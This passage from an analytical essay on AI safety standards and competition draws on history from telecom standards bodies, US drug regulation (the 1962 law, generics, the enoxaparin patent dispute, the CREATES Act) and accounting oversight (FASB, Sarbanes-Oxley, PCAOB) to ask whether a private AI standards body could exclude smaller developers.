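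The later fortunes of the companies are harder to reconcile with entrenchment. Of the companies that ran 3GPP's committees in 2000, Nortel went bankrupt in 2009, and Alcatel and Lucent merged and later became part of Nokia. Nokia and Motorola lost the phone market and sold their phone businesses. Samsung, which held a single post in 2000, became the largest phone maker in the world, and Apple, which had never made a phone at that point, became one of the most profitable. The old leaders did better in network equipment, where Ericsson and Nokia are still among the largest suppliers, though Huawei of China has joined them.

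The standards probably helped the newcomers. Anyone can download 3GPP's specifications and build a phone that works on networks worldwide, without persuading each carrier to adopt a new system. Nokia had influence over the committees, but that didn't help it compete with better phones.

### Which of these mechanisms could work in AI

Cross-licensing and just-in-time patents depend on patents that nobody can avoid. A test of whether a model helps with biological weapons will rarely involve such patents, and a standards body could easily require that its tests be free to use. The nearest equivalent would be a standard that requires a leading company's own software, such as a particular filter or testing tool, which other developers would then have to license. That risk is worth watching for, but a safety rule rarely needs to name a product.

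AI also lacks telecom's need for devices to work together. TruePosition could do little with U-TDOA on LTE until 3GPP had specified how to connect it. An AI developer, by contrast, can still sell its model if SAFA ignores its methods, and two safety standards can coexist in a way that two incompatible phone systems on one network cannot. A private AI standard should therefore be less able to exclude competitors than a telecom standard, unless a law or large customers require it.

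But the eSIM case shows that it takes little to create that pressure. Many businesses buy access to AI models through the big cloud companies. If those companies agreed to offer only models that SAFA had certified, they would be in much the same position as the American carriers. Google sells both AI models and cloud services, which makes such an agreement more plausible.

Preparation gives companies almost the same influence in AI as it did in telecom. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already exchange methods in the Frontier Model Forum, and they are working out SAFA's rules before deciding who else can join. Leiponen noticed that founders of telecom clubs could set the agenda and write special clauses to secure their own position, then open membership to everyone. A smaller developer that joins SAFA in its second year might be able to vote on every new proposal but still be bound by definitions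 that the founders settled in the first year. It would also have to send experts to the meetings, though it has few to spare.

Smaller AI developers are in one respect worse off than smaller telecom companies. The founders of telecom clubs eventually had to admit outsiders, because an equipment maker needs carriers to buy its equipment and other suppliers to build things that work with it. The leading AI companies do not need smaller developers' models for their own to work. They may want smaller developers' support for appearances or because a regulator asks for it, but these are weaker reasons to let those developers change the text of a standard.

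## Pharmaceuticals: how drug safety rules affected smaller firms and generics

Like the proposed AI rules, drug safety rules are meant to make a company show that a product capable of grave harm is safe enough before selling it. The drug rules are decades old, so economists can measure which companies gained and which lost. Small research companies lost a great deal, while manufacturers of generics (cheap copies of drugs whose patents have expired) came to supply about nine in ten American prescriptions.

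### The disasters behind the rules

In 1937 a liquid antibiotic made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 Americans. Congress then required manufacturers to send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe, but let them start selling it after 60 days unless the agency objected.

In the next disaster, around 1960, pregnant women in Europe and elsewhere took the sedative thalidomide for morning sickness, and some 10,000 children were born with missing or shortened limbs or other defects. The drug never went on sale in the United States because the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept asking the American manufacturer for more data. But the manufacturer had already given tablets to more than 1,000 American doctors to try on their patients, which the law allowed.

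In 1962 Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, which required a company to show in controlled trials that a new drug worked, as well as that it was safe, and to wait for the FDA's approval before selling it. The company also had to submit its plans to the FDA before testing the drug on people. Before 1962, as the Office of Technology Assessment's *Pharmaceutical R&D* explains, a company could start such tests whenever it felt ready.

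The Cato Institute (2024), a libertarian think tank, calls some of the thalidomide story a myth. It sees no reason to think that the FDA would eventually have rejected the drug, and quotes two drug researchers who believe that even the 1962 law would not have kept it off the market. Rats and mice, the usual test animals, mostly do not show the birth defects. This objection concerns approval, but the law also dealt with the tablets that reached patients before any review. The requirement to prove that drugs work was also valuable in itself. The FDA later re-examined about 3,400 products from before 1962 and judged roughly 1,000 of them ineffective.

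### Who paid for the extra trials

Far fewer new drugs appeared after 1962. In an influential early estimate, the economist Sam Peltzman used data from before the law to predict what would have happened without it. He concluded that the law had halved the number of new drugs each year and doubled the cost of developing one, and that these effects harmed patients as much as a tax of $300 million a year.

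But companies may have been running out of easy discoveries, and thalidomide had made everyone more careful. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, by Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, therefore compared the United States with the United Kingdom, which did not require proof of effectiveness in 1962. During the 1960s, annual introductions of new drugs fell to a third of their earlier level in Britain and to a sixth in the United States, according to the Office of Technology Assessment. On this evidence, the economists attributed about half of the American decline to the 1962 law.

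One of them, Lacy Glenn Thomas (not the Thomas who wants AI companies to regulate each other), then asked in *Regulation and Firm Size* (1990) which companies had borne the loss. He sorted companies by how much they spent on research and used British productivity trends to estimate how American companies would have done without the FDA's additional rules.

Smaller American companies suffered "devastating reductions in research productivity". The largest lost only a little, and their sales rose because they had less competition. The gain more than made up for the lost productivity, so Thomas concluded that the largest companies had apparently benefited from regulation. The Office of Technology Assessment adds that between 1960 and 1980 sales of new drugs from large American companies grew substantially, while those from all other American and British companies grew little or not at all. The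 theory of raising rivals' costs predicts this pattern.

A higher cost per drug cannot fully explain why small companies did so much worse. Suppose that a new drug used to cost $5 million to develop and now costs $10 million. A company with a research budget of $10 million a year can afford one drug instead of two, and a company with $200 million can afford twenty instead of forty, so both lose half their output. But a company also needs a department that knows how to run trials and deal with the FDA, and because the cost of that department is largely fixed, it takes up more of a small company's budget. A company with only one drug in trials may also not survive its failure, whereas a company with twenty expects several to fail. Finally, a regulator may work faster with a company it knows, even if it has no wish to favor anyone.

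Thomas's comparison has limits. Anything else that hurt small American companies but spared British ones would look like an effect of the FDA. Britain also tightened its own rules during the period, which would make the effect of regulation look smaller than it was. However, the Office of Technology Assessment reports that the economist Peter Temin found that drug companies grew a great deal in the 1950s and 1960s, but the industry hardly consolidated and did not become more profitable. The agency concluded that stricter rules had made drugs slower and more expensive to develop, but that nobody could say exactly by how much.

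Still, Thomas's study is the best evidence in any of these industries that a safety rule can help large companies at the expense of small ones. It does not show that the large companies wanted the rule. Senator Estes Kefauver began by investigating their high prices, and they fought much of his bill. In 1981 their trade association was still publishing studies criticizing the FDA, including one that found "unnecessary" regulations had cost nine companies $117 million in 1978. If Thomas is right, some of these companies profited from the system they complained about. AI companies may also misjudge which rules would help them, so a leading company's opposition to a rule is weak evidence that the rule would hurt that company.

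Since the rise of biotechnology, many new drugs have again started in small firms, which often sell or license them to a large company that can pay for the final trials. The rules no longer keep small firms from inventing drugs, but many of these firms depend on a much larger company to bring their drugs to patients.

### The shortened route for generics

The 1962 law also created a problem for generics. A company that wanted to copy a newer drug usually had to repeat the original manufacturer's trials, even though those trials had already shown that the drug was safe and effective. Few companies thought this was worth the money.

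In 1984 Congress let generic manufacturers skip those trials. Under the Hatch-Waxman Act, a company only has to show that its product contains the same active ingredient as the original and is bioequivalent, which means the body absorbs the ingredient at about the same rate and to the same extent. A study of a few dozen volunteers is often enough. In return, the original manufacturers got longer patents to make up for some of the time spent on trials and approval. Generics filled about 19 percent of American prescriptions in 1984 and fill about 90 percent today.

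Congress has also given small companies relief from fees. Since 1992 the FDA has charged companies for reviewing their applications, and the fee for a new drug with clinical data now exceeds $4 million. A company with fewer than 500 employees can have the fee waived for its first application. Generic manufacturers pay an annual fee based on how many approved products they have, and those with the fewest pay a tenth of the full amount. The relief helps, but it doesn't cover the trials for a new drug, which can cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

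The shortened route did far more for competition than the waivers because it removed a requirement that no longer protected anyone. It would help few AI developers, because it depends on one batch of a drug being chemically the same as another, and each newly trained model differs from earlier ones. A smaller developer that trains its own models is in the same position as the small research companies that Thomas studied. The closest AI equivalent of a generic manufacturer is a company that adapts someone else's open-weight model. If the original model has passed its tests, the company could perhaps test only its changes, though even small changes can remove a model's safeguards.

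### An international club without the generic makers

Regulators and industry associations from Europe, Japan and the United States founded the International Conference on Harmonisation (ICH) in 1990, so that companies would not have to repeat the same tests for every market. Each region sent its regulator and an association of companies that develop new drugs. Their experts drafted guidelines together, and the regulators then approved the final text and applied it in their own regions.

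Generic manufacturers sent experts to some of the drafting groups but had no seat where the members chose topics and settled disputes. Their international association, the IGBA (2015), pointed out that guidelines on matters such as purity and manufacturing still applied to them. Such rules can raise costs proportionally more for a cheap product. If a new purity test added one cent to the cost of a pill, that would be 0.2% of the price of a $5 brand-name pill but 20% of the price of a five-cent generic.

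ICH's best-known academic critics, the sociologists John Abraham and Tim Reed, had a different complaint. After studying its toxicology guidelines, most of which concern animal tests, they argued in the early 2000s that regulators and large companies had used claims of scientific progress to justify weaker standards. If they are right, the companies that took part used their influence mainly to save themselves money. Looser animal tests make drug development cheaper for every research company, including small ones, while patients bear the added risk. An AI standard written by the leading companies could fail in the same way, by setting requirements too low for every company.

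ICH's defenders reply that running the same test three times does not make a drug safer. A single set of tests saves money, uses fewer animals, and can get a drug to patients sooner. The savings matter most to small research companies that could not afford three sets. Generic manufacturers' share of American prescriptions also rose throughout the period, even though they had no seat at ICH.

In October 2015 ICH became an association under Swiss law, and it now has an Assembly of all its members and a smaller Management Committee. IFPMA's *ICH announces organisational changes as it marks 25 years of successful harmonisation* (2015) presented the change as a way to make ICH truly global. According to the Pan American Health Organization, ICH also wanted to depend less on industry money.

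The generic manufacturers' association, IGBA, joined the ICH Assembly in June 2016 after months of lobbying, as Pink Sheet's *Generics Industry Wins Battle For More Meaningful Role At ICH* reported. Two years later the Assembly elected it to the Management Committee, according to Swissmedic's *ICH Assembly in Kobe, Japan, 2 to 7 June 2018*. By then generic manufacturers had been working under other companies' guidelines for more than two decades, and joining the Assembly did not reopen those guidelines.

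### The hidden patent on a blood thinner test

The United States Pharmacopeial Convention (USP), a private nonprofit, has even more direct power over drug manufacturers. It writes quality standards for medicines, and federal law requires drugs to meet them. One of its tests led to a long dispute over enoxaparin, a blood thinner that Sanofi-Aventis sold as Lovenox. American sales were $2.7 billion in 2009, so a company that could make a generic version stood to earn a lot of money.

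Two groups were trying. One was Amphastar, a Californian company. The other was a partnership between Momenta, which had developed a version of the drug, and Sandoz, the generics division of Novartis. Amphastar alleged that under their 2003 agreement Momenta earned more as long as Sandoz had the only generic on the market. The First Circuit's *Amphastar Pharmaceuticals Inc. v. Momenta Pharmaceuticals, Inc* (2017) sets out what allegedly happened next:

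- The USP began to develop a standard test for enoxaparin. Zachary Shriver, a Momenta employee, sat on the panel. Momenta had applied for a patent on a way of checking the drug's quality, and Shriver was one of the inventors.
- Momenta and Sandoz complained that Sanofi had a patent application that might cover the proposed test, known as Method 207. The USP persuaded Sanofi to give it up. Nobody mentioned Momenta's own application.
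- Momenta got its patent in August 2009, and the USP adopted Method 207 in December.
- The FDA approved Sandoz's generic in July 2010 and Amphastar's in September 2011. Two days after the second approval, Momenta and Sandoz sued Amphastar for infringing the patent. A judge barred Amphastar from selling its drug, and it lost about three months of sales before an appeals court lifted the ban.

In July 2017 the jury in *Momenta Pharmaceuticals, Inc. et al v. Amphastar Pharmaceuticals, Inc. et al* decided that Amphastar had infringed the patent but that the patent was invalid. Judge Nathaniel Gorton of the US District Court for the District of Massachusetts then had to decide whether Momenta should have disclosed the patent to the USP. The written rules were ambiguous, but a former USP employee testified that members understood them to require disclosure, and Momenta itself had expected Sanofi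 to give up its patent. In February 2018 Gorton ruled that Momenta had broken its duty to disclose and could not enforce the patent against procedures that followed Method 207. The ruling did not cover another Amphastar procedure, which was different enough from that method.

The evidence that Momenta hid its patent application is much stronger than the evidence that it steered the USP toward Method 207. Sanofi had proposed the method. Momenta opposed it and asked the USP at least to allow alternatives, which the USP did. Shriver abstained from the vote. Gorton answered that Momenta had a financial reason to oppose the method because it used a different test itself, and that its opposition did not excuse its silence. Amphastar's witnesses also said that the FDA had expected Amphastar to use Method 207 whatever the USP allowed.

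Amphastar had meanwhile brought a separate antitrust case. Gorton dismissed it in 2016 because Amphastar's losses came from a patent lawsuit, and petitioning immunity protects people who go to court. The First Circuit reversed him, holding that a later lawsuit does not excuse earlier deception of a private standards body. The FTC (Federal Trade Commission) had supported that position. In March 2018, the US District Court for the District of Massachusetts let the case, *Amphastar v. Momenta*, go ahead because whether manufacturers had a practical alternative to Method 207 was a question of fact that it could not settle so early.

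The jury would also have had to decide whether the deception made any difference. In *Rambus Redux?*, Contreras (2018) expected this to be Amphastar's greatest challenge. An appeals court had thrown out a similar case against the chip designer Rambus because the standards body might have chosen the same technology even if it had known about the patents. The USP might likewise have adopted Method 207 anyway, though it could have asked Momenta to give up its patent first, as it had asked Sanofi. Amphastar had been using a very similar procedure since 2006, before the USP chose its test.

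In June 2019, before any jury had decided the question, Momenta and Sandoz agreed to pay Amphastar $59.9 million, and the companies dropped all their cases. According to DCAT Value Chain Insights' *Momenta, Sandoz Settle Generic Lovenox Suit with Amphastar*, the court also canceled the 2017 judgment on the patent at the companies' joint request.

Hospitals and health plans had sued separately because they had overpaid for the drug while Amphastar was held back. They settled for $120 million. In *Hospital Authority of Metropolitan Government of Nashville v. Momenta Pharmaceuticals* (2020), the US District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee called this an "extraordinary result" because it was more than half of the damages they had claimed, before any tripling. Sandoz paid $85 million and Momenta $35 million, according to Competition Policy International. The lawyers received $40 million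 of the total.

A member of SAFA could likewise have interests that it ought to disclose, such as a stake in a firm that audits its competitors.

### Safety programs as a reason to refuse samples

A generic manufacturer needs samples of the original drug to prove that its copy is equivalent, and it can usually buy them from a wholesaler. But some drugs are so dangerous that the FDA allows them on the market only under a program called a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS). The strictest programs limit who may prescribe, sell or receive the drug, so wholesalers cannot simply sell it to anyone who asks.

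The best example is thalidomide, which returned to American pharmacies in 1998 as a treatment for a complication of leprosy. Its manufacturer, Celgene, had to register doctors, pharmacies and patients and make sure that women taking the drug were not pregnant. These precautions were reasonable, and Celgene patented its method of controlling the drug's distribution. In 2014 the generic manufacturer Mylan sued Celgene, alleging that it was using the program as an excuse not to sell samples. Celgene denied this, and the companies settled in 2019.

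Brand-name companies that refused to sell samples to generic companies could say that they were protecting patients, and that they would be blamed if a generic company's tests hurt somebody. The FDA tried to remove this excuse by reviewing generic companies' testing plans and writing to the brand-name companies when a plan was as safe as their own programs. It also told them that selling samples would not break the rules. Some generic manufacturers reported that the refusals continued even after such letters (Congressional Research Service (2016)). Others argued that these programs were rare and covered only drugs that would otherwise be too risky to sell (Congressional Research Service (2017)). That is a good reason to keep the programs, but it does not justify refusing a buyer whose precautions the FDA has already approved.

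Congress passed the CREATES Act in December 2019. Covington's *CREATES Act Becomes Law* (2020) explains that a generic developer can now sue a brand-name company that does not sell it samples of its drug promptly and on "commercially reasonable" terms. A court can order the sale and award the developer up to the revenue the company earned from the drug during the delay. For a drug under a restricted program, the developer first needs authorization from the FDA, which checks its safety precautions. The act also protects the brand-name company from liability if the developer fails to take proper care.

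Generic and brand-name companies normally had to run a single safety program together, so a brand-name company could delay a competitor by dragging out the negotiations. Another part of the act made it easier for a generic manufacturer to use a separate program with comparable protection.

The law seems to work. Pink Sheet's *Generic Sample Access Process For REMS-Protected Brands Now Includes Agency Timeline* counted 60 authorizations and only two refusals, and the FDA has set itself a 120-day limit for each decision. In the first lawsuit under the law, Teva sought samples of a drug for Fabry disease, a rare inherited disorder, and dropped the case once the manufacturer, Amicus, agreed to supply them. These results do not show how many generics reached patients sooner, since a company with samples must still develop the drug and deal with any patents.

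### Telling a costly rule from an exclusionary one

Whether a rule is justified depends little on its cost. The trials required since 1962 are very expensive and probably ruined some small companies, but for a new drug they produce the evidence that protects patients. Refusing to sell a competitor a few thousand pills costs a brand-name company almost nothing, yet it can keep that competitor out of the market for years. The refusal protects nobody if the competitor would handle the pills just as carefully.

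A better test is whether patients would be in more danger if the smaller company did not have to meet the requirement, or could meet it in another way. If so, the requirement protects them, even if it also helps large companies. If not, it only keeps out competitors. The answer can change over time, as it did for generics. Trials of a drug made sense when nobody knew whether it worked, but repeating them was pointless by the time its patent expired.

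A company should not judge the safety of its own competitors. Celgene may have believed that Mylan's tests were dangerous, but it also stood to lose a great deal of money if they succeeded. The CREATES Act leaves the judgment about safety to the FDA, which sells no drugs. In AI, somebody would have to decide whether removing dangerous knowledge from an open-weight model is as safe as monitoring its users. Under SAFA as reported, a body set up by three companies that sell closed models would probably make that decision.

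Necessary safety tests will sometimes favor the leading companies because smaller developers cannot afford them. Exempting those developers would put the public at risk, but enforcing the rule would reduce competition. Fee waivers would not have saved the companies in Thomas's study, because fees were not their main expense. Governments could help more by paying for part of the testing, which would cost taxpayers money but would not require anyone to accept a more dangerous product.

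## Accounting: how large audit firms and companies influenced the rules

A private board writes the standards American companies use to calculate their profits, and a federal agency makes those standards binding. Hassabis's plan for AI would divide the work similarly. Accounting shows what large firms can do with influence over a private standard setter. It also allows a comparison of the periods before and after 2002, when Congress replaced part of the private system with a public overseer.

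### Who writes the standards and who pays

Accounting standards are rules for how a company works out figures such as its profit. Outside accountants, called auditors, check those figures by following auditing standards.

In the 1930s Congress gave the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) the power to set accounting standards, but the commission soon voted three to two to leave the work to accountants. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), a private board with seven members, has set the standards since 1973. Companies that sell shares to the American public must follow them, and many private companies follow them because their lenders insist. The board used to depend on donations and on sales of its publications. Since 2002 listed companies have had to pay a fee toward its costs, so no donor can threaten to stop giving.

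Most other countries use the standards of the International Accounting Standards Board in London. The board cannot compel anyone to use them either, but more than 140 countries and territories require them for most listed companies. Part of the board's funding still comes from voluntary contributions, including some from the largest accounting firms.

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the profession's own association, used to set auditing standards. Since 2003 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created, has set them for audits of listed companies.

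### The Metcalf report

In 1976 the staff of the U.S. Senate Subcommittee on Reports, Accounting and Management, under Lee Metcalf of Montana, investigated the eight largest accounting firms, known as the Big Eight. *Summary of the Accounting Establishment* (1976) describes how large a part these firms played in the profession and its committees.

| Measure | Big Eight's share |
|---|---|
| Certified public accountants in the US | 11–12% |
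| Members of the AICPA | 15% |
| Seats on the AICPA's council | 31% |
| Seats on its auditing standards committee | 38% (8 of 21) |
| Seats on the FASB | 43% (3 of 7) |
| Donations to run the FASB in 1975 | 39% |
| Companies on the New York Stock Exchange that they audited | 92% |

The staff concluded that the Big Eight controlled the AICPA and, through it, the FASB. The AICPA's directors elected the trustees who appointed the FASB's members, and the staff thought the board was independent "in name only".

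The numbers support a weaker conclusion. The Big Eight had far more seats than their share of accountants would suggest, but they audited nearly all the largest companies, so they employed many of the people who knew how to audit companies that size. They had no majority on the FASB and didn't always agree. One of them, Arthur Andersen, was suing the SEC to stop it from giving the FASB's standards official force.

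The staff's main complaint was that the rules were too lenient toward the firms' clients. A study sponsored by the AICPA itself found 80 different ways to report 31 kinds of transaction. A company could show a healthy profit or a severe loss depending on which it chose. This freedom came at the expense of investors who relied on the figures, but it made auditors who could offer it more valuable to the company's managers, who chose the auditor and approved the fee.

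There was less evidence that the Big Eight used the standards to shut out smaller auditors. Small and medium-sized firms usually lost a client to the Big Eight when the client sold shares to the public or a large corporation bought it, but accounting rules hardly caused this. The SEC routinely suspended small firms for misconduct and gave milder penalties to the three Big Eight firms that it disciplined. The staff also warned that the AICPA's committees let competitors meet in private, which gave them an opportunity to restrain competition. The staff asked the antitrust authorities to investigate, but did not show that the firms had restrained competition this way.

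The staff wanted the government to write both kinds of standards and inspect the auditors' work. The profession defended itself in *A response by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants* (1977). That year it also created a Public Oversight Board, which the SEC Historical Society describes as an independent private body. Congress left the standards in private hands, and as late as 2009 a House bill to put a federal board in charge of them did not pass.

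### Why a company might want to report a smaller profit

Economists have since tried to measure what companies wanted from the FASB by studying their letters to it. *Towards a Positive Theory of the Determination of Accounting Standards* (Watts and Zimmerman, 1978) was one of the first attempts.

In the 1970s the FASB considered making companies adjust their accounts for inflation, which would have lowered many companies' reported profits. Watts and Zimmerman predicted that large companies would support a change that lowered their profits, even though managers' bonuses often depend on profit, because high profits at a very large company attract demands for higher taxes and tighter regulation. They predicted that other companies would oppose the change if the extra bookkeeping cost enough to make lobbying worthwhile.

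The letters, from about fifty companies, fit this prediction, and company size was the most important factor. The sample is small and covers a single proposal, and large companies differ from small ones in other ways. Still, a large company may support a burdensome rule for reasons unrelated to its competitors. An AI developer might likewise welcome a safety standard because it hopes to avoid a stricter one.

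### The fight over goodwill

A later dispute concerned goodwill, the part of a takeover price that exceeds the value of the assets the buyer can identify. If a company pays $1 billion for a business with net assets worth $600 million, it records $400 million of goodwill. Under American rules in the 1990s, the company had to write off this amount over a period of up to 40 years, which reduced its profit every year.

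Companies could avoid the write-offs with a method called pooling, which added the two companies' books together and recorded no goodwill. Pooling was only for mergers that met certain conditions, but companies worked hard to meet them. By one estimate, AT&T paid between $50 million and $500 million to qualify when it bought the computer maker NCR. The SEC's chief accountant complained that many deals did not follow the intent of the rules.

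In 1999 the FASB proposed to abolish pooling and shorten the write-off period to 20 years, which would mean writing off $20 million a year in the example. About 60 percent of the companies that responded opposed ending pooling. Both houses of Congress held hearings, and some members introduced a bill to delay the change. The board still abolished pooling in 2001, but dropped the yearly write-offs. A company now has to reduce its goodwill only when it finds that the goodwill has lost value, a finding that depends largely on its managers' estimates.

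*The implications of unverifiable fair-value accounting* (Ramanna 2008) examined how the compromise came about. The 2007 thesis version identified 43 members of Congress who had defended pooling. Companies and trade associations that favored pooling had supplied, on average, 13.4 percent of the campaign donations these members received from political action committees, compared with 8.9 percent for other members. Ramanna does not claim that the donations bought anyone's support, since companies usually give to politicians who already agree with them.

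According to the thesis, 31 pro-pooling companies wrote again after the board revised its proposal, and 18 of them backed the version closest to the final rule. So did 8 of the 21 companies that had opposed pooling. In a larger sample of 115 companies, support for that version was stronger among companies with more room for judgment under it, such as those with several large divisions. Such a company can assign goodwill to a division that is growing anyway, and the growth will hide a failed takeover.

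These companies may also have disliked the yearly write-offs because they thought them arbitrary, as Ramanna acknowledges. Skinner's *Discussion of "The implications of unverifiable fair-value accounting"* (2008) doubts that they wanted to manipulate their accounts and offers a more benign explanation. But companies' later behavior gives some support to the suspicion of manipulation. Ramanna and Watts studied companies whose share prices suggested that their goodwill had lost value. They found that those with more room for judgment were more likely not to write it down, and found no sign that managers were acting on favorable private information about future profits.

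This is fairly good evidence that companies influenced a standard for their own benefit. But the benefit had little to do with shutting out competitors, because every company that made a takeover could use the new rule. The Metcalf report had described a similar problem, since flexible rules please the companies that have to follow them.

### Whether a standard setter's career matters

Companies can also influence a standard through the people who write it. Allen and Ramanna (2013), in *Towards an Understanding of the Role of Standard Setters in Standard Setting*, compared 149 FASB proposals from 1973 to 2007 with the careers of the 39 board members and 41 SEC commissioners of the period.

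Allen and Ramanna wanted to know whether each proposal made accounts more relevant to investors or less reliable. Relevance and reliability often conflict. For example, if a bank holds a loan that it could not easily sell, an estimate of the loan's current value is more useful to investors than the price the bank paid for it, but it is harder to check. To avoid relying on their own judgment of the proposals, Allen and Ramanna used 908 letters in which the largest audit firms had commented on them.

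When more of the board's members came from investment banking or investment management, the auditors more often described its proposals as increasing relevance and reducing reliability, partly because these members favored current values over past prices. The Metcalf staff had worried a great deal about auditors' seats on the board. About 40 percent of the members came from auditing, on average, but Allen and Ramanna found no clear effect of that background, which seems to have mattered less than a background in investment banking or investment management.

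But the board had very few bankers. It had none until about the mid-1990s, and in 2007 they were two of its seven members. Finance was growing throughout the economy in those years, and that alone might have led the board toward current values. The result did not depend on any one member, but Allen and Ramanna admit that lobbying may have affected who got the seats.

In a later book, Ramanna argues that the large audit firms responded to the spread of uncertain estimates by lobbying for "check-the-box-style rules", according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Corporate Accounting System Has Been Captured by Special Interests New Book Charges*. An auditor who has ticked every box is harder to sue if the estimates prove wrong. The companies that audit AI developers may well come to prefer checklists for the same reason.

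### From peer review to public inspection

For nearly 25 years after the Metcalf report, audit firms inspected one another in a system called peer review. In late 2001 the energy company Enron went bankrupt after hiding debts that its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had failed to expose. Deloitte, another of the largest firms, had just reviewed Andersen's work, and a few weeks after the bankruptcy it gave Andersen a clean report. Trump's promise that the signers of the White House accord would be "policing each other" roughly describes this failed system of peer review.

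The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 took inspection of auditors away from the profession and gave it to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which can also fine auditors or bar them from auditing listed companies. The SEC appoints the board's five members, only two of whom may be certified public accountants. The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and most others at least every three years.

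More than 600 small auditors, each with fewer than 100 listed clients, then stopped auditing listed companies, according to DeFond and Lennox (2011), *The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality*. Their exit may have been an improvement, although critics of AI standards fear this kind of drop in the number of competitors. The auditors that left had more often avoided peer review or broken the PCAOB's rules than those that stayed, and they received worse inspection reports. The auditors that took over their clients were also more likely than their predecessors to warn investors that a company might not survive. DeFond and Lennox conclude that the inspections improved auditing by encouraging bad auditors to leave.

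In *Further Evidence on the Effect of Regulation on the Exit of Small Auditors*, Fargher, Jiang and Yu tested this conclusion with different measures: how often clients had to correct their published accounts, and how much of the clients' reported profit came from accounting judgments rather than cash. By these measures, the auditors that left were no worse than the small firms that replaced them.

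The disagreement is partly about what makes an auditor good. A small firm might do careful work but skip peer review because of the cost, and DeFond and Lennox would count it as low quality. A firm that already planned to leave had little reason to follow new rules. But a client may never correct its accounts because a bad auditor missed the error. Their finding about warnings to investors is harder to dismiss, though an auditor may simply be more cautious with a new client. The rules drove out some bad auditors, but nobody has shown that all 600 were bad.

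Their departure did little to help the largest firms with their most important clients, because an auditor with a handful of small clients would not have competed for a company like General Motors. The Big Eight became four mainly through mergers. Two mergers in 1989 reduced them to six and another in 1998 to five, and Andersen collapsed in 2002 after prosecutors charged it with obstructing the Enron investigation. The Supreme Court overturned its conviction three years later, but by then its clients had moved to other firms. With only four large firms left, a regulator that wants to punish one of them severely has to consider what would happen to that firm's clients. A government that relied on three or four AI developers would have the same difficulty.

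### What internal-control audits cost small companies

Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act put a new burden on audited companies. Their managers must assess internal controls, the procedures that prevent errors and fraud in the accounts. At many companies, an outside auditor must also check these controls.

Much of this work is a fixed cost. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, reported in 2006 that listed companies worth $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, compared with $0.13 for companies worth more than $1 billion. These figures cover all audit fees, and most of the small companies did not yet need an internal-control audit. They therefore show that auditing in general costs small companies more relative to their revenue, which is good reason to expect the same of an added internal-control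 audit.

Better evidence comes from the SEC's decision to let small companies wait to comply if their public float, the value of the shares held by outside investors, was below $75 million. *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (Peter Iliev, 2010) used this cutoff to separate the rule's effects from everything else happening to small companies. Companies that had to comply reported their earnings more cautiously, as Congress had intended, but the rule also reduced the market value of small companies overall. Investors apparently thought it cost these companies more than it was worth.

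Other companies tried to stay below the threshold. In *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (2009), Feng Gao, Joanna Wu and Jerold Zimmerman found that companies with the extra time invested less and paid more cash to their shareholders than similar companies without it. These companies also reduced the number of shares held by outsiders. An exemption can spare a small company a heavy cost but also discourage it from growing. An AI threshold based on revenue or computing power could have the same effect on a developer just below it.

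In 2010 Congress permanently exempted companies below the size threshold from the outside audit of their controls. *SOX 404(b) exemption effects on auditor changes* (2016) examines the effects of this change. In 2012 Congress exempted most newly listed companies for up to five years, and in 2020 the SEC extended the exemption to many companies with annual revenue below $100 million. Managers of exempt companies still have to assess their own controls, so investors keep some of the protection.

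Large audit firms benefited from section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act because their clients had to buy more auditing. The firms had not asked for the act, which Congress passed largely because one of them had failed, and which put them under public supervision. If an AI standard made audits compulsory, auditors would benefit in the same way, whoever wrote the standard.

### The 150-hour rule

Laws can also limit competition for jobs within a profession. To become a certified public accountant in the United States, a candidate used to need 120 semester hours of college credit, about four years of study. Florida raised the requirement to 150 hours in the 1980s, and nearly every other state followed over the next few decades. The profession had long wanted this change. A 1969 committee report recommended that states require five years of study by 1975.

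Because the states adopted the rule at different times, John Barrios could compare states that had just introduced it with states that had not. *Occupational Licensing and Accountant Quality* (2022) found that the rule reduced the number of people entering the profession, and that it kept out strong candidates as well as weak ones. A fifth year of college costs both groups the same, and students with other options may decide to study something else. Accountants who qualified under the rule were no better than others, judging by their later careers.

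Accountants who already had licenses gained because fewer people competed with them. It is less clear that large audit firms gained at the expense of small ones, since a shortage of graduates makes it harder for both to find staff. When the shortage became serious, the AICPA itself supported another route into the profession. Since 2025, Ohio and many other states have passed laws that let candidates qualify with a bachelor's degree and an extra year of work experience.

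State legislatures and licensing boards adopted the 150-hour rule, so public control did not prevent a requirement that kept people out of the profession without making accountants better. The rule was also hard to undo. Ohio acted to reverse it more than forty years after Florida adopted it.

### The PCAOB under new leadership

The PCAOB is now becoming less strict. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish it and move its work to the SEC, but the provision did not pass the Senate. The SEC then replaced most of the board. The new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, is a retired auditor who held several senior posts at EY, one of the four largest audit firms (JD Supra, *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*).

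The PCAOB's budget also fell from $399.7 million in 2025 to $362.1 million in 2026, according to King & Spalding's *PCAOB Approves Budget Decrease for 2026* (2025), and the chair's salary fell by 52 percent. This November the PCAOB approved a further cut, to $350 million for 2027 (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). In August the board planned to close the office that represents investors (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*).

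The PCAOB's *Statement on the Proposed 2026-2030 Strategic Plan* promises to listen more to stakeholders, to concentrate inspections on firms' systems of quality control, and to save enforcement for significant violations. A large audit firm has a department for quality control, while a firm with five partners may have one person who works on it part-time. If inspectors mainly want to see a well-documented system, the change could favor the large firms. But small firms may also benefit if inspections become cheaper or the PCAOB stops pursuing minor paperwork violations. It is too early to tell which effect will be larger.

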